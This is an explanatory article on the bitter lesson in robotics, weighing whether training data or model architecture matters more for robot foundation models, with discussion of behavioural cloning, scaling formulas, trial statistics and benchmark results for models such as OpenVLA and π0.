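# The bitter lesson in robotics: does the choice of training data matter more than model architecture?

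## What a robot foundation model is and what the bitter lesson says

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in artificial intelligence research, general methods that can use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers already know about a problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for early work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argued for it in a short web essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Many roboticists draw the further conclusion that robots will become general through the right kind of training data, and that specialised model designs will matter much less. They mainly have in mind robot foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that engineers then adapt to many tasks and robots.

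That further conclusion belongs to the roboticists. Sutton wrote about computation, hardly mentioned data, and did not discuss robots.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument begins with the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as though the computing power available to them will never grow. With fixed computing power, an obvious way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge, and this works for about the length of a project. Then much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. Sutton names two such methods: search, in which a program works through enormous numbers of possibilities, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself to experience. Sutton concedes that researchers could in principle pursue both human knowledge and computation, but in practice time spent on one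 takes away from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method until extra computation helps it little.

The premise about cost has held for the chips that train AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

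Sutton's evidence is historical. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, successful Go programs combined search with learning, playing against themselves to learn how to evaluate positions. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes to neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions. In Sutton's reading, built-in knowledge helped early in each field, but progress then stalled until a method that scaled with computation brought a breakthrough.

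Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, examined about 200 million positions a second, but the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them, a rule about how much a rook is worth behind a pawn that can capture, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen also objects that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win without saying when. He guesses that a purely self-taught program would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. The essay therefore gives little guidance to a company that wants a working robot in three years.

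In *A Better Lesson*, a reply from the same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing training data. Sutton counts convolutional networks as a success for general methods, but people designed their front end so that an object looks the same to the network wherever it appears in the picture. Someone also has to assemble and label the training set, which for Brooks is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a rule directly. Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing, but Epoch AI's figures have not borne this out so far for AI chips. His point about ingenuity has held up better, and it applies directly to robots. If Brooks is right, a laboratory that decides which chores its robots should practise, in which homes and in what proportions, is putting human knowledge into the system through the data.

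Sutton's essay mentions training sets only once, in a remark on speech recognition, and gives no advice on choosing between text, video and recorded robot movements. The choice hardly arises in board games, because a computer can simulate the rules exactly and a program can use computation to generate its own experience by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go this way, starting from the rules alone. Nobody has equally exact rules for what happens in a kitchen, so a robot's experience has to come from somewhere else. Language models could draw on the internet, and GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), mostly from the web. Brian Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that no comparable public stock of data exists for robots.

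On architecture, meaning the design of the model itself, Sutton does argue for building in less. He would leave out "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", ideas that much of traditional robotics relies on. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, describes the traditional approach as a chain of hand-built modules for perceiving the scene, planning a motion and controlling the motors, all based on equations for rigid bodies and contact. Errors accumulate along the chain, and the simplified equations fit a factory line much better than a house. Robot learning replaces the chain with a single model that learns from data to turn sensor readings into movements.

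### From camera image to movement

Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) built one at Google for a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, which worked in office kitchens. When a person tells the robot to pick up a drinks can, for example, the policy receives the instruction and the six most recent camera images and outputs eleven numbers. Three set the gripper's movement (left or right, forward or back, up or down), three set its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. Three more steer the robot's base, and the last switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The robot acts on these numbers, the camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats three times a second until the policy outputs the stop signal or time runs out. One complete run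 is called an episode.

*CLIP-RT* (2024) lists the command for rolling its robot's arm a quarter turn counterclockwise as a row of eight numbers. The fourth is −1.5708, which is −90 degrees in radians. For a five-degree turn, the fourth number is −0.0872.

Because the policy observes the scene again before each action, it can react when the can slides or someone nudges the table. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) puts it, the policy has learned a mapping from situations to actions rather than one fixed sequence of movements.

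The speed at which a robot must act limits the size of its model. Brohan and colleagues found that people took two to four seconds to do the same tasks, and concluded that the robot had to act at least three times a second. That left the model less than a tenth of a second to compute each action, which ruled out a very large network. Theirs had 35 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Later policies are far larger and slower. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists RT-2, a 55-billion-parameter model that ran on a cloud service and produced one to three actions a second. The usual remedy is for the policy to predict a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, which the robot executes before the model processes another image. With chunks, π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence,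 sends up to 50 commands a second. But the robot then acts for a moment on an image that is already out of date.

This complicates the bitter lesson for robots, since computation that is cheap in a data centre may not be available on board. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every model whose makers name the hardware runs on desktop or data-centre processors. Computers small enough to fit inside a robot appear only in systems that leave most of the computation to a remote machine.

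### How a policy learns

Most policies learn from demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot remotely through a task (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and its actions. For RT-1, Google collected about 130,000 such demonstrations over 17 months with 13 robots, covering more than 700 instructions.

The policy is then trained much like a language model, except that it predicts the next movement instead of the next word. Given a moment from a recording, it predicts what the operator did, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The policy assigns a probability π(aₜ | i, x₀, …, xₜ) to action aₜ at step t, given the instruction i and the images x so far. Training minimises the sum of −log π(aₜ | i, x₀, …, xₜ) over all the recorded steps, which makes the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. This is called behavioural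 cloning, a form of imitation learning.

That formula doesn't measure whether the robot ends up holding the can. Success affects training only through the choice of demonstrations, and Brohan and colleagues trained only on successful episodes. A small mistake by the policy can carry the robot into positions that the demonstrations barely cover, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse. The range of situations in the data therefore matters as well as the number of demonstrations.

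Teleoperation data match the robot's abilities exactly because the robot itself made the movements, but they are expensive to collect. Potter explains that each hour takes a robot and a person to drive it, the controls are clumsy and often give no sense of touch, and only a fraction of the recordings proves useful. Researchers are therefore interested in cheaper sources, such as demonstrations that a person records with a handheld, sensor-equipped gripper and no robot.

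Large policies usually learn in two stages, pre-training on broad data and then fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples from the task or robot at hand. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics maker, pre-trained its robot foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of hand-held gripper recordings from more than 1,700 settings. The second stage used data from several kinds of robot, including over 7,200 hours recorded with the company's own robots in real homes. Fine-tuning for a single new task can require few examples, and Kadam and Parsa count several projects that used only about 50 demonstrations. Post-training includes fine-tuning and anything else that follows pre-training, such as reinforcement learning on the robot.

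The recordings depend on the body that made them. A robot's embodiment is its physical form, including its joints, gripper or hand, and sensors. A command to close a two-fingered gripper has no direct equivalent for a five-fingered hand, and a camera on the wrist records a different scene from a camera across the room. Researchers use the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between the body that produced the data and the robot that must act. One response is to pool data from many bodies. The Open X-Embodiment collection, which 21 institutions put together, began with more than a million recorded runs from 22 kinds of robot.

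Pooling helps with variety but still leaves robots with far less data than exists in text and images, so many groups start from a model already trained on web data. A vision-language model (VLM) trains on images and text and answers questions in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot actions. In a typical case from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the model receives one camera image and the instruction "put eggplant into pot" and outputs seven numbers for the change in the gripper's pose and opening. "Pre-training" can mean either the VLM's original training on web data or, as in *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the later stage that first enables the model to act.

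Some robots run on a language model without using a VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems whose model only chooses among ready-made skills. Kadam and Parsa also distinguish VLAs from the Gemini 4 models that Google introduced for robots in October and November 2026, which control an arm by writing and running code. World-action models, which predict future video together with the actions, are robot foundation models but not VLAs.

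### Data, architecture, size and computation

Robot policies can differ in four ways, and a comparison of data and architecture has to separate them. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper on a VLA with public weights, describes all four.

| What can change | What it covers | In OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples: how many, what kind, how varied | 970,000 robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment |
| Architecture | The design: layers, image encoders, form of the action output | Two image encoders feeding a language model that writes actions as symbols |
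| Model size | The number of parameters | 7 billion |
| Computation | The processing spent on training | 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, or 21,500 chip-hours |

Computation can vary while the other three stay fixed. Language models usually pass over their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA went through its data 27 times, because performance on real robots kept improving until the model correctly predicted more than 95% of the recorded actions. More computation did not always help, since higher-resolution input images tripled the training time in its tests and made no difference to the results.

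The other factors are harder to separate. The developers tried adding DROID, a large and unusually varied robot dataset, but the model never learned to predict its actions well, and they dropped it for the last third of training. They suspected that a bigger model, or a bigger share of DROID in the mix, might have worked better. If a bigger model would have helped, the value of a dataset depends on the size of the model trained on it.

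OpenVLA also beat RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, with about a seventh of the parameters. This suggests that size was not the deciding factor, but it does not settle whether data or architecture was, since the two models differed in both and OpenVLA's developers attribute the improvement to both.

An experiment that seems to change only the architecture may also change the data. In early trials, OpenVLA tested different underlying VLMs with the same robot dataset. LLaVA beat IDEFICS-1 by 35 points on tasks where the robot had to choose the right object among several, and Prismatic gained roughly another 10. OpenVLA attributes Prismatic's lead to its paired image encoders. But each VLM had learned from images and text before it was trained on robot data, and the details of the training data for Prismatic's main components were never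 published.

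## The argument that data matters more than architecture

The roboticists who cite Sutton have supplied the argument about data that the essay lacks. It runs roughly like this:

1. In language and vision, general networks that learn from examples beat systems that people had designed around the problem.
2. Once those networks had won, most further gains came from more data and more computation, while the basic design changed little.
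3. Robots have no record of actions comparable to the text and images on the internet.
4. Progress towards general robots therefore depends on finding a source of data that grows without roboticists paying for every hour of it, and that carries over to a robot's movements.

The argument assumes that robot control resembles language closely enough for the same history to repeat. Several of the objections attack that assumption.

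### The evidence behind the premises

The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from language models. Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* starts with GPT-2, for which OpenAI refined the transformer, a network design from Google. Since then, Vedder writes, architecture has "mostly taken a back seat" to training objectives, data and scale. GPT-3 was a larger version of the same design, trained on more web text with the same objective of predicting the next word fragment. Vedder thinks this worked because almost every new web page contained something new, if only a new kind of typing error, so the model could not rely on memorisation. By contrast, a robot that packs the same box ten thousand times produces a lot of data, but almost all of it is repetitive.

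Jack Morris makes a broader historical case in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. Morris counts four breakthroughs, each of which brought a new source of data into large-scale use. Deep neural networks used ImageNet, a large database of labelled images, and transformers used text from the web. Training on human feedback added people's judgements of good writing, and reasoning models learned from automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The underlying methods were mostly decades old. Morris also cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data.

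That example only partly supports Morris. The two designs performed equally well after a year of work on architecture, which suggests that several good designs can reach the same limit but gives little evidence about careless ones. The history could also support the case for architecture, because much of the web's text existed before the transformer helped researchers exploit it. Morris replies that some other design would probably have come along, but that can't be tested.

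The third step is the least disputed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) named "collecting the right data" as the key stumbling block for robots. Raw video is plentiful. Morris gives a rough figure of 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, so 200 minutes of uploads would match the length of Xiaomi's 100,000-hour collection of gripper recordings. But a video of someone folding a towel doesn't record the forces or joint movements involved.

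### Where the data might come from

Karol Hausman, then a robotics researcher at Google, proposed "Bitter Lesson 2.0" in January 2023. Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper. Hausman kept its structure but looked for an outside trend that would supply more data, because he assumed that robots alone could never generate enough. He chose foundation models, which he described as a distilled form of internet-scale datasets. Other industries had strong reasons to keep improving these models, and robots that used them would improve as a result.

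One of Hausman's examples was SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose the robot's next step from a set of ready-made skills. When the team replaced the language model with a stronger one, PaLM, the robot performed better and could handle requests in other languages.

The roboticist Chris Paxton is much harsher about SayCan in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. He says its skills worked only in certain contexts, the robot was bad at stringing them together, and it drove to hard-coded locations with a conventional planner. Making robots do things still required robot data. On this account, a better language model helped the robot choose what to do next but barely improved its ability to do it. Hausman has since co-founded Physical Intelligence, which trains its own robot foundation models. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he and his colleague Tobi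 Springenberg argue that a lack of intelligence holds robots back more than poor hardware does, and they expect foundation models to fix this.

The 2025 International Conference on Robotics and Automation ended with a debate about whether data is enough to solve robotics. Writing afterwards, Paxton, who used to favour planning and modular methods, said he now thinks that it is, "eventually". He credits the current boom to two projects that made demonstrations cheap to collect, ALOHA (a kit for steering two robot arms remotely) and UMI (a hand-held gripper). He ranks them above Diffusion Policy, a method that generates a movement by gradually refining random noise. Diffusion Policy was a big advance in imitation learning, but researchers still had to guide a heavy $30,000 arm by hand to collect demonstrations, whereas a mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000 in total.

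Paxton's own account suggests that architecture matters too. He describes RT-X, a Google model, as clumsy and jerky, and notes that it lacked the diffusion component that later models use to generate actions. He also says that the models built on the Open X-Embodiment collection, including OpenVLA, "didn't really work", although they had a very large pool of robot recordings available. Cheap data collection probably did more for the field than any single model design, but Paxton's examples don't show that it was enough by itself. He expects teleoperation data to run out eventually and robots to collect their own data.

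Vedder makes the boldest claim, that robot learning is "falling to The Bitter Lesson" and will follow the same path as language models. He describes the field as "science rich and data poor", between the period when language labs scraped whatever they could find and the period when they began to design a curriculum. His main evidence is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Vedder describes it as the first publicly released vision-language model to pre-train on both teleoperation recordings and egocentric video (filmed with cameras that people wear). It could control robots on basic tasks without training on those tasks. But Vedder does not expect robots to become reliable by imitating recordings, and he wants to add reinforcement learning in simulation.

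### How far more data can go

A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a robot's failure rate depends on its training data as follows:

error = a·N^(−b) + g

Here N is the amount of data, and a sets the size of the error that more data can remove. A better architecture lowers a. The exponent b sets how quickly the error falls as data accumulate. The last term, g, is the error that remains however much data is added, because the data don't match the robot. For instance, they may come from a different body or lack a sense of touch. The formula is an illustration, although researchers do fit power laws like its first term to real results.

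Halving the first term requires N to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about 10 when b = 0.3. Cutting the term to a quarter therefore takes about 100 times the data.

The table shows failure rates for made-up values. In the baseline, a = 0.4 and g = 0.10, with N in thousands of hours.

| Hours of data | Baseline | Better architecture (a = 0.2) | Better-matched data (g = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
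| 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 12.5% | 7% |

Halving a has the same effect as collecting ten times the data. But neither change affects g, so the baseline robot and the one with the better architecture would both still fail 10% of the time with unlimited data. At 1,000 hours, the better architecture helps more than the better-matched data. They help equally at about 21,000 hours, and beyond that the better-matched data helps more. Two roboticists could therefore give opposite advice and both be right if one has a small dataset and the other a huge one.

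The example assumes that architecture affects only a, which favours the data side. If a new design raised b from 0.3 to 0.4, halving the first term would take less than six times as much data instead of ten times as much, and the design's relative advantage would grow with the dataset.

Architecture may also lower g. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (Jin, 2026) describes an attempt to teach a surgical robot from recordings of people's everyday activities. Direct transfer could fail because both the body and the task were different. A modular model that learned reusable patterns of movement transferred much better when the everyday activity shared the right underlying structure with the surgical task, but activities with little relevance to surgery gave little or no benefit. The modular design therefore reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. Jin's models were small, and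 larger ones might behave differently.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that data matters more than architecture can mean different things. The most modest claim is that data is today's bottleneck. Hardly anyone denies this, but it doesn't show whether researchers should work on data or architecture, because an architecture that needed a tenth of the data would relieve the same bottleneck.

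A stronger claim is that effort spent on data currently brings a larger gain than the same effort spent on architecture. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* contains an early version, the hypothesis that prioritizing high-quality datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold compared with purely algorithmic advances. Whether the claim holds for robots depends on what data collection and model work cost. A laboratory with 1,000 hours of demonstrations needs 9,000 more for a tenfold increase, which five operators could record in a year at 1,800 hours each. A laboratory with 100,000 hours needs 900,000 more, or 500 operator-years, and by then it might do better to hire people to work on the model. Cheaper collection tools delay that point, which is why Paxton's two projects matter so much to this claim.

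The strongest claim is that architecture stops mattering in the long run. James Betker (2023) reached it after a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In a passage from *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he reports that nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point, given enough parameters and training time. He concludes that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, "nothing else". In the formula, this means that the first term shrinks towards zero and every design ends up at the same g.

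Betker's conditions are hard to meet on a robot. The model must run quickly, which limits its size, and the data run out long before the first term becomes negligible. The bottleneck claim is therefore in tension with the long-run claim, because the scarcer the data, the more the design still matters. In May 2026, Jin saw no clear evidence that robot learning had reached the scale at which models generalise strongly to new tasks. GPT-6 Astra came out a few months later, but robot learning on basic tasks is still a long way from the limit Betker describes.

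### Whether robots are enough like language models

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who built ImageNet, called the power of big data "a sweet lesson" on Lenny's Podcast (2025) and expected it to play a role in robotics too. But she said she envied language researchers, whose models learn from words and produce words. Robots have to produce actions in a three-dimensional world, and web video, though plentiful, contains no such actions, so researchers have to supplement it with teleoperation or synthetic data. Li concluded that the bitter lesson is "still to be tested" in robotics.

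In the formula, g starts small for a language model that writes text and large for a robot that learns from video. Part of Li's objection is easy to answer, because a language model can output movements in much the same way as words if actions are written as symbols, as they are in OpenVLA. The model still needs examples of movements, though. The better reply is that recordings of actions can go into a general model's training along with everything else, as Vedder says happened with GPT-6 Astra, which appeared after Li's interview. How much of the gap the cheaper sources can close is still disputed. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks surrogate data, which stand in for a robot's own experience, can supplement real robot data but not replace it.

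Li also pointed out that a robot needs a body, a supply chain and a useful job. In 2005 a Stanford car won a race of about 130 miles through the Nevada desert, and twenty years later self-driving was still unfinished. Cars are also simpler than robots, since they move on flat surfaces and are meant to avoid touching anything. Li accepts that deep learning may make progress faster this time. Li's argument is a good reason to doubt short timetables for household robots, but it has little bearing on whether a company should spend its next million dollars on data or model design.

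Fei-Fei Li has a commercial interest in this argument, because her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional worlds, and she expects such models to supply much of the missing information. In July 2026 she appeared with Yunzhu Li and the investor Martin Casado in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) to explain why World Labs had bought Yunzhu Li's company, SceniX. They discussed how simulation could help robots and why training robots may need a fundamentally different approach from training language models.

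### Human design and human data

Brooks has another objection to the second step. In 2019 he gave the example of an image network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. His point about training sets applies here, since people would have to supply that knowledge in either the network or the labels. His own lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including ingenuity, money and electrical power. He noted that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Such high power use is a serious problem for a small battery-powered robot.

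Sutton later conceded some of this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided that the algorithms scale with computation, as convolutional networks and transformers do. Brooks's examples of human design are therefore compatible with Sutton's later view, but they are much harder to reconcile with the claim that architecture stops mattering. Brooks's total-cost rule is the right test for the claim about effort, because the total should include the work of cleaning and labelling data.

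Sutton's remarks cause a bigger problem for the roboticists who cite him. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that these models do exploit massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He said language models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". Behavioural cloning from teleoperation fits that description. By Sutton's standard, then, a company that hires hundreds of people to record demonstrations is repeating the mistake of relying on human knowledge, on a larger scale.

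Patel asked why a system could not start from human data and then learn from experience. Sutton replied, much as he had in the essay, that this is possible in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He also noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaZero did not, yet both surpassed human players. Patel's argument is stronger for robots, because a robot that starts with no skills will spend its early attempts dropping things, and demonstrations are an efficient way past that stage. Sutton may still be right about where most of the learning will eventually come from.

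Experience also fits the fourth step of the argument better than teleoperation does, because a robot at work produces more experience every day, whereas teleoperation needs a person for every hour. Jin draws the same conclusion and calls experience the missing axis of scaling. However, robots gather experience slowly. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, while a robot in a kitchen has to wait for water to boil. Simulation would remove the wait, but Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it is far simpler than the world.

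Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, he says, experts would have to work out what the training data should contain before anyone could generate useful data. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that a model's falling error could show which dataset is better, Javed replied that engineers would still have to produce the datasets.

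Recorded data also depends on human judgement. Language researchers cut Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes by removing cookie notices, repeated passages and other junk. Paxton reports that at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, the data work was the most gruelling part of building its Kimi K2 language model.

*The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an essay that grew out of the 2025 conference debate, helps explain why choosing data might still be a better use of human knowledge than designing a specialised model. Any learner needs some basis for preferring one generalisation over another, and researchers can supply it through the model, the data or the training process. The essay draws on Andrew Wilson's argument for a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions over a model that rules solutions out. A poor choice of examples often works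 like a soft preference. A laboratory can add blue mugs to a dataset that contains too many red ones, but somebody has to redesign an architecture that can't represent the right solution.

This defence fails when the recordings leave out something the robot needs. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) argues that ordinary single-camera video lacks the contact information needed for fine manipulation, however much of it is collected. It recommends three-dimensional recordings and touch sensing, and notes that some models of 3D objects learn from fewer than a million examples while image generators use billions. It also concedes that this apparent saving in data needs proper measurement, since the models do different jobs. The article was a reply to the researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who regards 3D as the kind of hand-crafted representation that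 Sutton warned about. It answers that objects really do have three-dimensional shapes, so recording them is measurement. Sitzmann's worry is reasonable for a model that must convert every scene into a 3D map before it can act. It is a weaker objection to adding a depth camera or a touch sensor, because the model can learn to ignore a useless signal.

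## What a robot trial can show about data and architecture

Both sides of the argument cite success rates, meaning the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. In each trial, researchers set up the scene and let the policy run until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The success rate estimates how often the robot would succeed over an endless run of trials, and the estimate is poor after only a few.

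### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials. A robot that really succeeds 80% of the time would do at least that well in about 7% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence of 95% reliability. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

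Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 successes in 20, the interval is centered at 0.877 with a half-width of 0.114, so it runs from about 76% to 99%. For 9 successes in 10, it runs from about 60% to 98%.

Telling two policies apart takes far more trials. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each policy needs roughly this many:

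n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant, 7.85, limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish a policy that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials of each. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 356 trials each, for 60% against 70%. Detecting a five-point difference takes about four times as many trials, but distinguishing 50% from 90% takes only about 17 of each. Twenty trials of each can therefore show that a new method works where the old one often failed, but not that it is slightly better.

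Real trials are slow. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested policies on a cheap desktop arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Each attempt could last up to 30 seconds, and resetting the balls took another 20. At that pace, 770 trials would take almost 11 hours. Most researchers run far fewer. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 robot papers, including those on OpenVLA and π0, and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Pooling many tasks gives a tighter estimate of the average, but not of any single task.

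Researchers can use fewer trials by running both policies on the same scenes, because only the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), for example, a new training method and its baseline attempted the same 1,506 simulated tasks. Among the tasks with a changed camera, the new method alone solved 71 and the baseline alone solved 9, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs can reveal a 20-point difference, whereas the formula above requires about 90 separate trials of each policy to distinguish success rates of 50% and 70%. The same paper warns that how well a trial supports a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried. Even a hundred attempts at one mug would not show that the robot can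 handle other objects.

### Why published systems cannot simply be ranked

*What Matters* (June 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, points out that the best-known systems change the underlying pre-trained model, the form of the action output, the data mixture and the post-training all at once. Their results show that a combination works but not which part was responsible, and running more trials would not solve this problem.

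The choice of fine-tuning method alone can decide whether a robot succeeds. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, in two ways on the same demonstrations. One method trained small add-on matrices amounting to 0.07% of the model, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. The other trained the whole part of the model that produces actions, and the robot succeeded in 130 of 200. Cowling chose the second method after a pilot on the same robot, which may have inflated its success rate a little, but not by 60 points. Someone who tried only the first method could have concluded that a large pre-trained model was useless for this task.

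Training every model on the same demonstrations doesn't fully separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data. Arkhangelskiy, whose company Positronic Robotics runs the PhAIL benchmark, fine-tuned four models on the same 449 recordings of a robot moving objects between bins, then tested them with an operator who didn't know which model was running. π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 performed about equally, and both beat a much smaller network called ACT on most measures. But π0.5 and GR00T had already been trained on large amounts of robot data, while ACT usually starts with none, so the models still differed in both data and design. Four reasonable ways of scoring the same runs also produced three different winners, and swapping the positions of the camera and the bins changed GR00T's score by 22 points.

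### An experiment that separates the causes

To separate the effects of data and architecture, a laboratory would train each of several architectures on each of several datasets, with equal effort on tuning. It could then measure the effect of either one by varying it while holding the other fixed. The full set of results would also show whether an architecture's value depends on the data it is trained on.

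Cowling's study comes close to such a grid, with four policies and five amounts of data. These are the success rates of two of the policies, with 40 attempts behind each figure:

| Policy | 25 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 28% | 93% | 65 points |
| π0.5, pre-trained on other robots | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The interaction is the 60-point difference between the two gains. π0.5 is the better choice for a laboratory with 25 demonstrations, but a laboratory with 100 has no reason to prefer it. ACT's lead at 100 demonstrations could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but π0.5 had clearly lost its large advantage. The study covers one task on one arm, and the operator knew which policy was running. Every policy also trained for a fixed number of steps, so adding demonstrations meant fewer passes over each one, which may have limited π0.5's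 performance. Because π0.5 differs from ACT in both pre-training and design, an experiment that also trained π0.5's network from scratch would better separate their effects.

Measuring an interaction between data and architecture takes many trials because the calculation combines four uncertain success rates instead of two. Near 50% success, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 785 trials in each of four cells, or more than 3,100 in total, while detecting a 10-point difference between two success rates takes about 770 in total. *What Matters* found few studies that came close to isolating even one factor.

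### What happens when the test scene changes

Simulation makes large tests practical, although a simulator, unlike the real world, can pause while a slow model computes. The usual simulated benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of 130 household-style tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Its weakness is that it tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and background stay the same, and only the starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score well by memorising one movement per scene.

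Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on scenes they had changed in ways that left the tasks reasonable. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% in the hardest conditions. When the researchers moved the target object more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing.

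*What Matters* summarises this as a drop from above 90% to near 0% when positions, instructions or layouts shift. In the main results of Zhou and colleagues, performance fell most when positions or tasks changed. Rewording an instruction often did little harm, apparently because the models made little use of the instruction.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors separately across ten models. The table gives success rates for three of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that produces actions faster.

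| Model | Standard test | New camera view | New starting pose of the arm | Reworded instruction | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are three points apart on the standard test, but OpenVLA-OFT leads by 44 points with a new camera view. Fei and colleagues attribute part of that lead to its extra camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% from new viewpoints.

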